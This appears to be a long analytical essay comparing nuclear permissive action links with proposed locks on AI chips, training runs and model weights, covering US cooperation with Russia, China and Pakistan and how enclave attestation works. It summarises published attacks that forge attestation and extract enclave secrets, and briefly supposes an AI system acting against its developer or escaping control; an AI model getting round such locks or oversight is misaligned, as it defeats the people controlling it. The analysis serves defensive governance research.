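Passing on the tacit knowledge behind a complex lock requires long conversations between weapons engineers, while a simple lock needs much less contact. Long conversations are risky for both sides, because the Americans might reveal how their own warheads work and the recipients would have to describe their weapons to a foreign power so that the lock would fit. Ding argues that engineers who already know and trust each other can manage these risks, and that without such relationships the transfer of a complex lock tends to fail even when both governments would benefit.

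### A speech for the Soviet Union

The Kennedy administration wanted Moscow to hear about the locks and copy the idea, and in 1962 the locks were simple enough to explain in a speech. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them that December at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. A journal published his text in 1963 as *Arms Restraint in Military Decisions*.

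Soviet designers could learn from a speech that a weapon can require a code from headquarters and that the Americans thought this worth paying for, but not how to build a weapon that disables itself when someone tampers with it. The Americans themselves had not yet put such a weapon into service. Soviet engineers were capable of working out what the speech did not cover.

The case shows that a government can help a rival while giving up little when it is mainly sharing an idea. It is weaker evidence about cooperation, because the Soviet Union did not have to give anything in return or let anyone near its weapons. The Soviet Union later had its own coded locks, but it is hard to know how much the American example influenced them.

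### Working with Russian laboratories

By the 1990s the technology was much more complicated, and the United States was more worried about theft than about a rogue Soviet commander. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, leaving Russia's weapons laboratories short of money and their nuclear material poorly protected. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together directly, and that he first visited the Russian counterpart of Los Alamos in 1992.

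From 1994, a formal programme called the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange brought the two countries' scientists together to discuss storing and monitoring nuclear material and verifying disarmament. They agreed on security rules beforehand and mostly shared procedures and general techniques, which kept specific weapon designs out of the discussion.

This fits Ding's theory well, since the subject was complex, the scientists had extensive contact and the cooperation lasted for years. But the United States also risked less than it would have elsewhere. Hecker describes the Russians as peers. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so American know-how was unlikely to transform the Russian arsenal. Russia also had its own coded locks by then, so the exchange was more an example of general cooperation on nuclear security than of one country giving another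 a PAL.

### China's request

Harold Agnew, whose 1961 memo had proposed the American locks, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982. He had left Los Alamos by then and went as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, and he took the request back to Washington. According to Hecker, Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

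The legal argument was doubtful. The treaty prohibits nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts any country that tested one before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had tested its first bomb in October 1964. The officials may have had a better reason to refuse, such as protecting American weapon designs, and cited the treaty because it was convenient.

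Relations between the laboratories grew closer over the next decade. The Chinese physicist Yang Fujia had been friends with Ray Nix, a Los Alamos theorist, since they worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Yang arranged visits in both directions, including one by American weapons scientists to Lop Nur in 1990. Chinese researchers also spent long periods at Los Alamos working on basic physics and on methods of accounting for nuclear material.

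These visits suggested that China could have used help. Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that Chinese designers had focused on making their weapons reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked protection against a nuclear explosion if an accident set off the conventional explosive at a single point. In a paper for Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, the group proposed working with the Chinese laboratories and guessed that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

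When Hecker returned in October 1994, his hosts said they were particularly interested in working on weapon safety and security, and he recommended this to Curtis. But the State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and protecting nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it, and most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to Pakistan's and North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. As a result, Los Alamos lost its close contact with the Chinese weapons designers.

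The American laboratories hoped that success in the permitted areas would build enough trust to return to weapon safety. In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a system for guarding and tracking nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. The following year a committee of the House of Representatives published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads. American officials and members of Congress then discouraged contact with China, and China cut off contact with the laboratories.

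Hecker tried to restart the programme in 2004. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted the Americans to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The Cox Report had led many Chinese people to believe that their own weapons scientists had merely copied others' work, and Qian would not drop his demand.

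The damage lasted. After Chinese and American experts met in July 2026, NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reported that strategic competition had derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries were still talking outside official channels.

Hecker's account supports part of Ding's theory. The laboratories thought they needed more trust before they could discuss weapon safety, and politics ended the programme before they reached that point. But the account also suggests that the scientists trusted each other more than their governments did, and that trust between scientists was not enough.

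Hecker had a stake in the programme, so he may be inclined to blame Washington for its failure. Some of his own observations also help explain the officials' caution. He thinks China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked even more than it wanted particular facts about weapons, because that knowledge stays useful for longer. If so, the close contact needed to share a complex lock would also have given China some of what it needed to build a better weapons programme.

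### Pakistan and the fear of a kill switch

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The attacks of September 2001 made the United States much more worried that terrorists might steal a Pakistani weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million over six years to help Pakistan protect its arsenal. The money paid for training and for equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors.

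The administration considered sharing PALs too. According to Sanger and Broad, many of the government's nuclear experts were in favour, but other officials feared that the technology would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons.

The suspicion was reasonable. Some American weapons already had a command that disabled them, so Pakistan knew such a device was possible, and it had no reason to assume the two countries would stay on good terms. Pakistani engineers could have taken a sample lock apart to look for a hidden circuit, but Sandia's early experience showed that skilled people can easily miss a weakness when they examine a switch. Pakistan would also have had to trust that the other locks matched the sample.

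Pakistan could avoid the danger of a hidden kill switch by building its own locks with American advice. But good advice would require more of the conversations that worried American officials. A finished lock reveals less about how to design one but requires the recipient to trust the supplier more. The Soviet Union did not face this choice in 1962 because it learned of the idea from a public explanation, which could not contain a hidden kill switch.

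American officials had other reasons to refuse Pakistan. Helping with its weapons might have looked like a reward for building them and encouraged other countries to build their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also a much more serious obstacle than it was with China, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state.

Another objection was that locks might make Pakistan's weapons more dangerous. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, reports that policymakers feared better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. American commanders had accepted locks because they wanted to disperse their own weapons, but a similar effect was less welcome in Pakistan.

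A lock could increase the total risk of unauthorised use. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of unauthorised use is 1 in 10,000 for a weapon stored in pieces, 1 in 1,000 for an assembled weapon without a lock, and 1 in 5,000 for an assembled weapon with one. The lock makes an assembled weapon five times safer. But if having locks leads the government to assemble weapons that it would otherwise have kept in pieces, the risk from those weapons doubles.

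The objection holds only if Pakistan would have kept its weapons unassembled without the lock. If it was going to assemble them anyway, refusing to help would only make them easier to misuse. American officials therefore had to predict Pakistani military policy, which was probably harder than judging the lock itself.

### What four cases can show

Several explanations fit these cases about equally well:

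| Case | Technology | Contact between weapons engineers | Other influences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Very little | The speech gave away few secrets | The United States described the idea in public |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Friendly but closely supervised | Fear of espionage; hostility in Congress | Cooperation on nuclear material, but no locks |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | The treaty; rewarding proliferation; riskier deployment; fear of a kill switch | Other security aid, but no locks |
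| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Fear of theft; Russia was already a nuclear peer | Years of cooperation on warhead security |

The worry about rewarding proliferation explains why the United States refused to help Pakistan, but not why it refused to help China, which had been a nuclear power since 1964. The Cox Report explains why cooperation with China ended in 1999, but not why the United States rejected Agnew's request in the 1980s, when relations were fairly good. Ding's theory is better than either explanation because it applies to all four countries.

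However, a simpler explanation that also fits all four cases is that the United States may have helped when doing so would reveal little that the other side could use. The Soviet Union got only a general idea of the locks, and Russia already knew how to build advanced weapons, whereas China and Pakistan had much more to learn.

The best test of the two explanations would be a country whose engineers were close to the Americans but whose weapons were much less advanced. China in 1994 comes nearest, and the American government refused to let its own laboratories work on weapon safety there, which favours the simpler explanation. Ding could reply that contact with China was never as deep as with Russia. That is true, but partly because Washington restricted it.

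With so few cases, an explanation can also fit by luck. Imagine one that has nothing to do with the real causes, so that its prediction for each country is no better than a coin toss. It would still get all four right 1 time in 16. If researchers tried four such explanations, and their predictions were independent, the chance that at least one would fit every case is

1 − (15/16)^4 ≈ 0.23.

The archival records and interviews Ding uses help with this problem because they show what officials argued about at the time, which a count of outcomes cannot. They make it plausible that trust between engineers mattered, but it is much harder to tell from four cases whether trust mattered more than secrecy or politics.

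### Safety techniques that also make AI more capable

Ding's lesson for AI is that governments should help scientists in rival countries build relationships early, because sharing complex safety technology may depend on them later. A RAND commentary drew a similar lesson in January 2025, when RAND's president was Jason Matheny, who has called for a permissive action link for AI. The commentary recommended that Americans get to know Chinese AI safety specialists even without an ambitious joint project, so that closer cooperation would be possible if the United States later wanted it.

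But RAND was more worried than Ding about giving away too much, because many techniques that make an AI system safer can also make it more capable or more useful to a rival. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. A developer can use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to promote the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. A test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks can help a developer improve that ability. Research into how models work internally, which aims partly to check that they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips.

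The worry about Pakistan's readiness also applies to AI. A more controllable model is more attractive to an army or a power company. If Chinese organisations responded to better safety techniques by giving AI more dangerous jobs, there might be more serious accidents even though each system was safer. As with Pakistan, this depends on whether they would have given AI those jobs anyway.

RAND partly accepted the objection that China's researchers would soon discover most of these techniques themselves, but thought a lead of even a few months might matter if progress became much faster. It therefore preferred cooperation on less technical subjects, such as how to manage risks, which dangerous abilities should cause alarm and how companies should report incidents. American officials might even learn about reporting from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required it in some form.

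This advice is safer for the United States, but it would not produce a lock. The nuclear equivalent would be an agreement to report missing weapons, which is useful but would not stop a thief from using one. A shared lock for AI models would need detailed work on chips and encryption, where both sides would have secrets to protect.

### The American and Chinese dialogue on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to something close to what RAND had recommended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. Later that week, after President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a communication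 channel for incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue was due to meet by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be slightly more technical than incident reporting, and the risk would depend on what the countries shared. As RAND's example of the cyberattack test shows, handing over a test could help the other side train a more dangerous model, while agreeing on when to test reveals very little.

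A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

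By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate meeting of the dialogue. Their public statements did not mention sharing technology for securing models, and the dispute over chips would make sharing it difficult, since a lock on a model's weights depends on the chip that runs it. So far the two governments have mainly promised to talk and to warn each other, which requires far less trust than the exchange with Russia did. If they keep meeting, their specialists may at least get to know each other before either side needs to ask for more.

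## What have people meant by a permissive action link for AI?

People who use the phrase "permissive action link for AI", or propose something like one, have meant four different things: a safety technology that a country would want its rivals to have, a rule that several parties must approve a risky use of computing power, a lock on AI chips, and a lock on a model's weights. A permissive action link on a nuclear weapon is part of the weapon, stops someone who already has the weapon from using it, and opens with a secret code. A lock on weights has all three features, while a safety technology for rivals may have none.

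The four ideas also differ in purpose. The table matches each idea with the closest of the four objectives Wiesner set out for Kennedy, which ranged from stopping a lone psychotic to making a captured weapon useless.

| Meaning | What it locks | Against whom | Who holds the code | Closest of Wiesner's objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology for rivals | Possibly nothing; in one version, an autonomous weapon | The rival's own rogue users | The rival's government, if there is a code | Preventing unauthorised use by troops |
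| Approval by several parties | A large training run or other big computing job | A developer acting alone | Regulators, auditors or other bodies, each with its own key | Legal and political control |
| Lock on the chip | The chip's ability to compute | Smugglers, thieves and unlicensed operators | A government, chip maker or other licence provider | Protection after seizure, but of the chip only |
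| Lock on the weights | The model | Thieves and, in some versions, the developer | The developer or an oversight body | Protection after seizure |

### A safety technology for rivals

The comparison goes back at least to 2020, when Jason Matheny, according to Ding, called for a permissive action link for AI. He meant a safety technology that the United States would want its rivals to have too. Matheny was then a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president. CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China* describes him as the founding director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Ding's source is probably Matheny's May 2020 interview with the podcast Eye on AI, which was mainly about working with allies and the need for AI war games.

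The commission developed the idea in its final report in 2021. NSCAI's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended more work on features that would keep unauthorised people from using or reprogramming advanced autonomous weapons. A drone with such features would be unusable to whoever captured it, much like a locked nuclear bomb. Under the proposal, the Departments of Defense and Energy would fund the research, and the United States might share the results with Russia and China.

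But a note to this recommendation describes an AI equivalent of the PAL more broadly, as a technology that would reduce the risk of "unauthorized or accidental escalation by an AI system" without greatly improving the system's military performance. The commission was unsure whether one existed. The description doesn't require a code or a lock, and it covers accidents, whereas a PAL guards only against people. It could include the "automated escalation tripwires" that the commission proposed elsewhere in the chapter, which would prevent automated systems from escalating a conflict in certain situations unless a human intervened.

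The original nuclear locks, which inspired the commission's test, might have failed it. They let commanders disperse their weapons, which made the force more likely to survive an attack, and the locks would fail if that counts as better military performance. The commission kept some flexibility by saying that governments would have to consider any sharing case by case. It also dated the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union to the 1970s, although McNaughton had described the locks publicly in December 1962.

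Sharing a safety technology has an advantage over a treaty, because a government that wants to control its own weapons has a reason to install a good lock even if nobody checks. The commission opposed a ban on autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors would need access to the weapons' code at short notice, which states were unlikely to allow.

In 2025, RAND used the phrase in Matheny's sense, giving PALs as an example of earlier cooperation with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identified shared protocols and ways for countries to verify each other's claims about AI as two areas of research that might suit such cooperation. Both could be valuable, but neither is a way to lock a model, so this broad use of "permissive action link" takes the name and the diplomatic history from nuclear PALs without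 the device.

### Approval by several parties

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Girish Sastry and colleagues in February 2024, used the PAL as a precedent for shared control over AI training. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, and the paper discusses dividing control of the "start switch" for the riskiest training runs. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body would hold digital votes and vetoes. Each would sign a proposed job with a secret key, and the chips would start only after checking that everyone had signed.

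Sastry and colleagues describe PALs as systems that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. Some nuclear procedures do require this, but it isn't a defining feature of a PAL, because one person who knows the whole code can open one. The Minuteman launch vote, which normally took two crews, is a better precedent for requiring several people to agree.

The proposal still resembles the nuclear lock in an important way, because a company could own the chips but be unable to use them for a particular job. But the lock applies to training. Once a model has been trained, a thief could copy its weights and run them elsewhere without anyone's signature, unless another lock protected them.

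The case for shared approval is that one careless developer can cause harm to everyone. Suppose that ten companies could each start a dangerous training run, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

Suppose that five independent reviewers must all approve each run, and each makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time. They would approve only one in 100,000 dangerous runs, but also only 59 per cent of safe ones, because one mistaken veto is enough to stop a run. Requiring only three of the five approvals would let through more than 99 per cent of safe runs and just under 1 per cent of dangerous ones.

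These invented numbers make review look better than it would be in practice, because the reviewers would probably all rely on information from the developer and could easily make the same mistake. Sastry and colleagues point out that this information may also be commercially sensitive. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer might use one to prove some facts about a training run while keeping its methods secret.

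They also warn that dividing control can concentrate power. Giving every member of a group a veto may stop one reckless company, but it also lets any single member block useful research. They call the whole proposal speculative and think only extreme circumstances might justify it. The proposal is closest to Wiesner's objective of legal and political control, since its main purpose is to give outsiders a say in what a developer does.

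### A lock on the chip

Some proposals would make an AI chip stop working, or slow down, without a valid licence. Sastry and colleagues discuss this separately from their voting scheme and don't compare it to a PAL, although it is closer to one than the voting scheme is. A small processor on the chip would hold a digital certificate that a regulator would renew periodically, perhaps with the chip's manufacturer running the system. The method could help enforce export controls because the lock would keep working after the chip changed owners.

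*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a version in which each licence covers a fixed amount of work. Imagine a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and has a licence for 10^21 operations. It can run for

10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 10^6 seconds,

or about eleven and a half days. A thief who takes the chip just after a renewal gets nearly all of that time. Smaller licences would leave the thief with less, but honest operators would need renewals more often and would suffer sooner if the licence provider went offline. This is the always/never problem again, although a nuclear lock stays open once a crew has unlocked it, until someone locks it again.

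Writers often call such devices off-switches, which can be misleading. A lock keeps a machine off until the right code arrives, even if communications fail, whereas a machine with an ordinary off-switch keeps running until it receives a signal to stop. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025) describes a lock, despite its title. It proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip, all of which check for a valid licence. An attacker without a licence would have to defeat a great many circuits to use the chip, much as a thief would have to take a bomb apart to reach its lock.

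The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, used the term more broadly in its advice to the Trump administration. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) called on the government to require an off-switch in every advanced AI system, partly to guard against an AI escaping human control. PALs on nuclear weapons don't have to guard against this, because a bomb can't try to unlock itself.

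A code that turns off chips also gives attackers a new target. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its developer's wishes, might use it to shut down computing that people depend on. A government could abuse it too. Foreign buyers of American chips might reasonably share Pakistan's fear of a hidden kill switch.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends several such controls. Chips could report their location, lock themselves if someone tampers with them, connect only to chips on an approved list, and require regular authorisation from the company that provides the computing power. The paper compares chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. This fits better than a comparison with the PAL, because chips are a scarce ingredient of AI and the model is the finished product.

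The difference matters if someone steals a model, because a thief can't use a locked chip but can run unencrypted weights on any suitable chip that has no lock. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects secure chips to replace older ones gradually, so for years a thief could look for an unlocked one. Chip locks therefore meet Wiesner's hardest objective, protection after seizure, only for the chip.

### A lock on the weights

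A lock on the weights protects the model itself, so it is the closest of the four to a nuclear permissive action link. But proposals differ on whom the lock should keep out.

In the commercial version, the developer holds the key, and the lock stops thieves and customers who haven't paid. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* traces this approach to a 2024 RAND playbook that proposed 167 measures for protecting weights, including decrypting them only inside a secure enclave. The paper's example of such hardware is Nvidia's H100, the first graphics processor with confidential computing.

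The "model locking" scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would also restrict the developer, whose researchers could train and test a model but would need a third party's approval before deploying it or transferring it elsewhere. Governments would have to require the largest or riskiest projects to use chips with the lock, and auditors could visit training centres to check. According to the paper, the lock would not prevent misuse inside the company after training and would mainly serve to delay or control deployment.

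The company's position would closely resemble that of an allied air force with a locked American bomb on its aircraft. It would have its own computers and a model it had trained, but would need a code from outside to deploy the model. The scheme therefore combines two of Wiesner's objectives, satisfying outsiders that they have control and making a stolen copy useless.

A developer can combine this kind of lock with approval by several people. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI companies, emphasises two-person approval for operations on the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. It recommends enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person knows all of it, as the military did with some early nuclear combinations. One reason is that private companies have limited means of checking whether their employees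 work for a sophisticated adversary. Under the general guidance it draws on, organisations should also consider the risks of dual approval when safety requires an immediate response.

Tying a model to hardware doesn't always create a lock. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes chips from the company Taalas that have a model's weights built permanently into their transistors. A thief can't simply copy the weights as a file, but without a separate lock, someone who steals the chip may be able to use the model, just as someone who had an early bomb without a PAL could use the bomb.

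The design most like a nuclear PAL is the secure weight module, which Gekker and colleagues rank eighth in importance among their research priorities. It would store the weights and do all the model's computing inside a tamper-resistant boundary, with no general-purpose software and only a very limited channel for outside requests. If the module also needed a code from outside to run, a thief who stole the whole module would be in much the same position as one who stole a locked bomb.

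## How would a lock on model weights work, part by part?

Suppose an AI company wants to run its model in a rented data centre without letting anyone there copy the weights. It can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a chip that passes a check. Some of these steps closely resemble the use of a permissive action link, but the check on the chip has no nuclear counterpart.

### From storage to use

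The company first chooses a long random key, encrypts the weights with it and sends the encrypted file to the data centre. The file corresponds to a locked bomb in a depot, but its lock is harder to bypass. A thief who steals the bomb has everything needed to explode it and can try to bypass the switch that blocks its arming circuit, but the encrypted weights are unusable without the key. In this respect the file is more like an Honest John rocket whose arming plug is kept somewhere else.

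The chip then has to prove its identity. Nvidia fuses secret keys into its H100 AI chip during manufacture (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), and the chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. Certificates from Nvidia show that the signature on the chip's attestation report belongs to a genuine chip.

A PAL has no counterpart to this report from the chip. A missile crew checks that an order comes from headquarters, but headquarters doesn't check that a warhead is genuine, because the military knows where its weapons are and who guards them. The AI company, however, may know very little about a chip it has rented.

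A key server compares the report with a list of approved chips and software. It does roughly the job of the command post that holds the unlocking codes, except that it follows fixed rules instead of waiting for an order. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the enclaves in AMD's server processors, notes that attestation shows which code a machine loaded, not whether the code is correct. So if approved software has a flaw that lets the weights out, the server will still release the key.

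When a report passes, the server sends the key in a form that only the enclave can read. This corresponds to sending and entering a weapon's enabling code, and it is the closest match of any step. Nobody at the data centre has to see the key, whereas soldiers had to know the numbers to open the early combination locks.

The enclave now decrypts the weights, and the model starts answering requests. The lock is open, as it was on the nuclear bombs aboard alert bombers. A busy model may run for weeks, and the weights stay readable inside the enclave throughout.

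When the job ends, the enclave erases the key and the readable weights, leaving only the encrypted file. This resembles relocking a bomb, but a crew can also change the bomb's code, which makes the old code useless. A company can encrypt its weights again with a new key, but anyone who copied the earlier file can still open that copy with the old key.

### Why a twelve-digit code would fail

The newest PALs in the public record use twelve-digit codes, which are hard to guess largely because the lock allows few tries. An encrypted file can't count wrong guesses. A thief can copy it to other computers and test keys there, and the right key will be obvious because it turns the file into sensible weights. A twelve-digit code has 10^12 possible values, so a thief who tests a billion a second will try them all in

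10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes.

Encryption therefore uses much longer keys. A key of 128 bits, meaning 128 ones and zeros, has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Even at 10^18 guesses a second, trying them all would take

3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds,

or about 10^13 years. That is nearly 800 times the age of the universe, and although a thief would on average need only half of it, guessing is hopeless. In ordinary digits the key would be 39 digits long. A crew under attack might well mistype it, but a server won't.

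A designer could still use a short code by storing the long key in a chip that releases it only for the right code and erases it after ten mistakes. This brings back the nuclear lock's limit on tries, but the protection then depends on the chip, because a thief who can read the key directly doesn't have to guess the code.

### Three places to put the lock

Engineers have proposed several ways to tie a model to hardware. The main ones differ in where someone could find usable weights.

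| Design | Where the usable weights are | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave in a present accelerator | In a protected part of an ordinary server | In commercial use |
| Secure weight module | In a sealed device that does nothing but run models | Research proposal |
| Hardware-keyed model | Only on a chip with the right key or physical properties | Experiments |

An accelerator is a chip that specialises in the calculations AI needs. Enclaves on accelerators reduce speed only a little if engineers set them up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Protection slowed a model with 229 billion weights by about 1.5 per cent on four accelerators and 3 per cent on eight. With badly configured software, the slowdown was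 30 to 40 per cent. Training on eight accelerators slowed by 10 to 13 per cent, because the accelerators exchange more data during training and have to encrypt it.

These results remove one excuse for leaving a model unlocked, at least if it fits on one server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread over several servers or the time initial attestation takes. They work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from a low figure, and they cite a similar result from Nvidia, which sells the chips. But Asad and Grunseid compared runs on the same machine, which is much fairer than comparing two different systems. Their results also supersede Ansari's statement in April 2026 that enclaves on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several accelerators.

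It is less clear how well an enclave hides the weights in the accelerator's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves this memory unencrypted and that its successor, the B100, encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in the accelerator's memory. But *CloakLM* (2026) says that both generations keep the weights unencrypted in memory, because encrypting them would slow every calculation too much, and use access controls to stop unauthorised programs from reading them.

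Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure. The encryption overhead they measured came from the connections to and between accelerators, so their tests don't settle the disagreement. If *CloakLM* is right, an access rule protects the weights at this point, but they aren't encrypted, so anyone who can get past the rule can copy them.

### Attacks with cheap equipment

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published the WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks on enclaves. All three used a device placed between a server's processor and its main memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, according to SecurityWeek. The TEE.fail device cost under $1,000 to build (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026), although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. TEE.fail takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*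 (2025), or about 15 minutes according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which would hinder a burglar but not the machine's owner, who already has it.

The weakness is in how the processors encrypt main memory. The same data in the same memory location always encrypts to the same result, so someone who watches the memory traffic can learn from the repetitions. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers did not have this flaw. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel changed the method for servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. AI models need a lot of memory, so the older, safer method would have been of little use for them.

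TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a secret that let them forge an Intel server's attestation reports, even though the server passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI software outside any enclave, by using a report from a different computer. A key server that relied on these checks could send the key to an unprotected machine.

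This is more serious than picking one lock. It is as if a thief with a stolen bomb could convince headquarters that he was the authorised crew and get it to send him the code. Even perfect encryption of the weights would not prevent this.

Intel and AMD did not dispute that the attacks worked. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix in its responses to TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) and Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel indicated it could not repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

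Intel and AMD can reasonably argue that the attacks only confirm that physical security is the data centre operator's responsibility. They designed these enclaves for data centres with guards, where the main worry is a hacker or a dishonest employee working through software. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that customers trust a cloud company to keep its buildings secure, even though the enclave stops the company's software from reading their data.

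But this is a poor basis for comparing an enclave to a PAL, because the government built PALs for the case in which the guards fail and someone else has the weapon. Current enclaves protect a model against many software attacks, but they depend on guards to keep intruders away from the machine. If a thief takes the server before it has received a key, the encryption still protects the model, unless the thief can use the server to obtain a key by fraud. An ally or customer who has the server legally and wants to copy the model is harder to stop, because the server will receive the key in the normal way.

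Guards aren't always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract a root secret from AMD's older Milan server processors using software alone. The processor uses this secret to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. Ansari also lists earlier attacks on Intel's enclaves, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, and concludes from them that enclaves are difficult to make robust in practice. Manufacturers can repair many software flaws, but a company has to trust that nobody used one to copy its weights before the repair.

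### Checking who has the machine

To counter the physical attacks, the key server could check who controls a machine before releasing anything. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation issue a signed certificate for each processor in its buildings, containing the processor's unique identification number. The server then compares the number in the attestation report with the one in the certificate. A thief could extract the signing key from a processor at home and use it to forge reports, but the key is tied to that processor's number, which has no certificate.

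The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel processors. An organisation that sells a machine or suspects an attack can also cancel a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors.

Cloud companies have been slow to provide this kind of proof. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft signed a statement that a protected machine was in its cloud, but Google's standard protected machines had no such signature. So someone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce a report that looked the same as one from a Google data centre. According to the post, Google was reportedly working on a fix.

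A certificate of this kind is useful, but security still depends on guards, because Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, such as a bribed technician. NATO's alert aircraft were in a somewhat similar position before the locks were introduced, when the guard might be one sentry with a carbine, although a modern data centre has far better security.

### The secure weight module

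In 2026, Gekker and colleagues proposed a secure weight module that would protect the weights even from someone who has the hardware. An enclave runs on a general-purpose computer and depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would replace those components with a single device that can only run a model.

The advantage of having fewer parts is easy to illustrate with invented figures. If 30 components each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one is

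1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26 per cent.

With five components, it is about 5 per cent. Each part of the simpler device might still be more likely to have a flaw, since the parts would be new. But Gekker and colleagues think the device's simplicity could let engineers prove mathematically that parts of the design are secure, which is probably impractical for a processor with billions of transistors.

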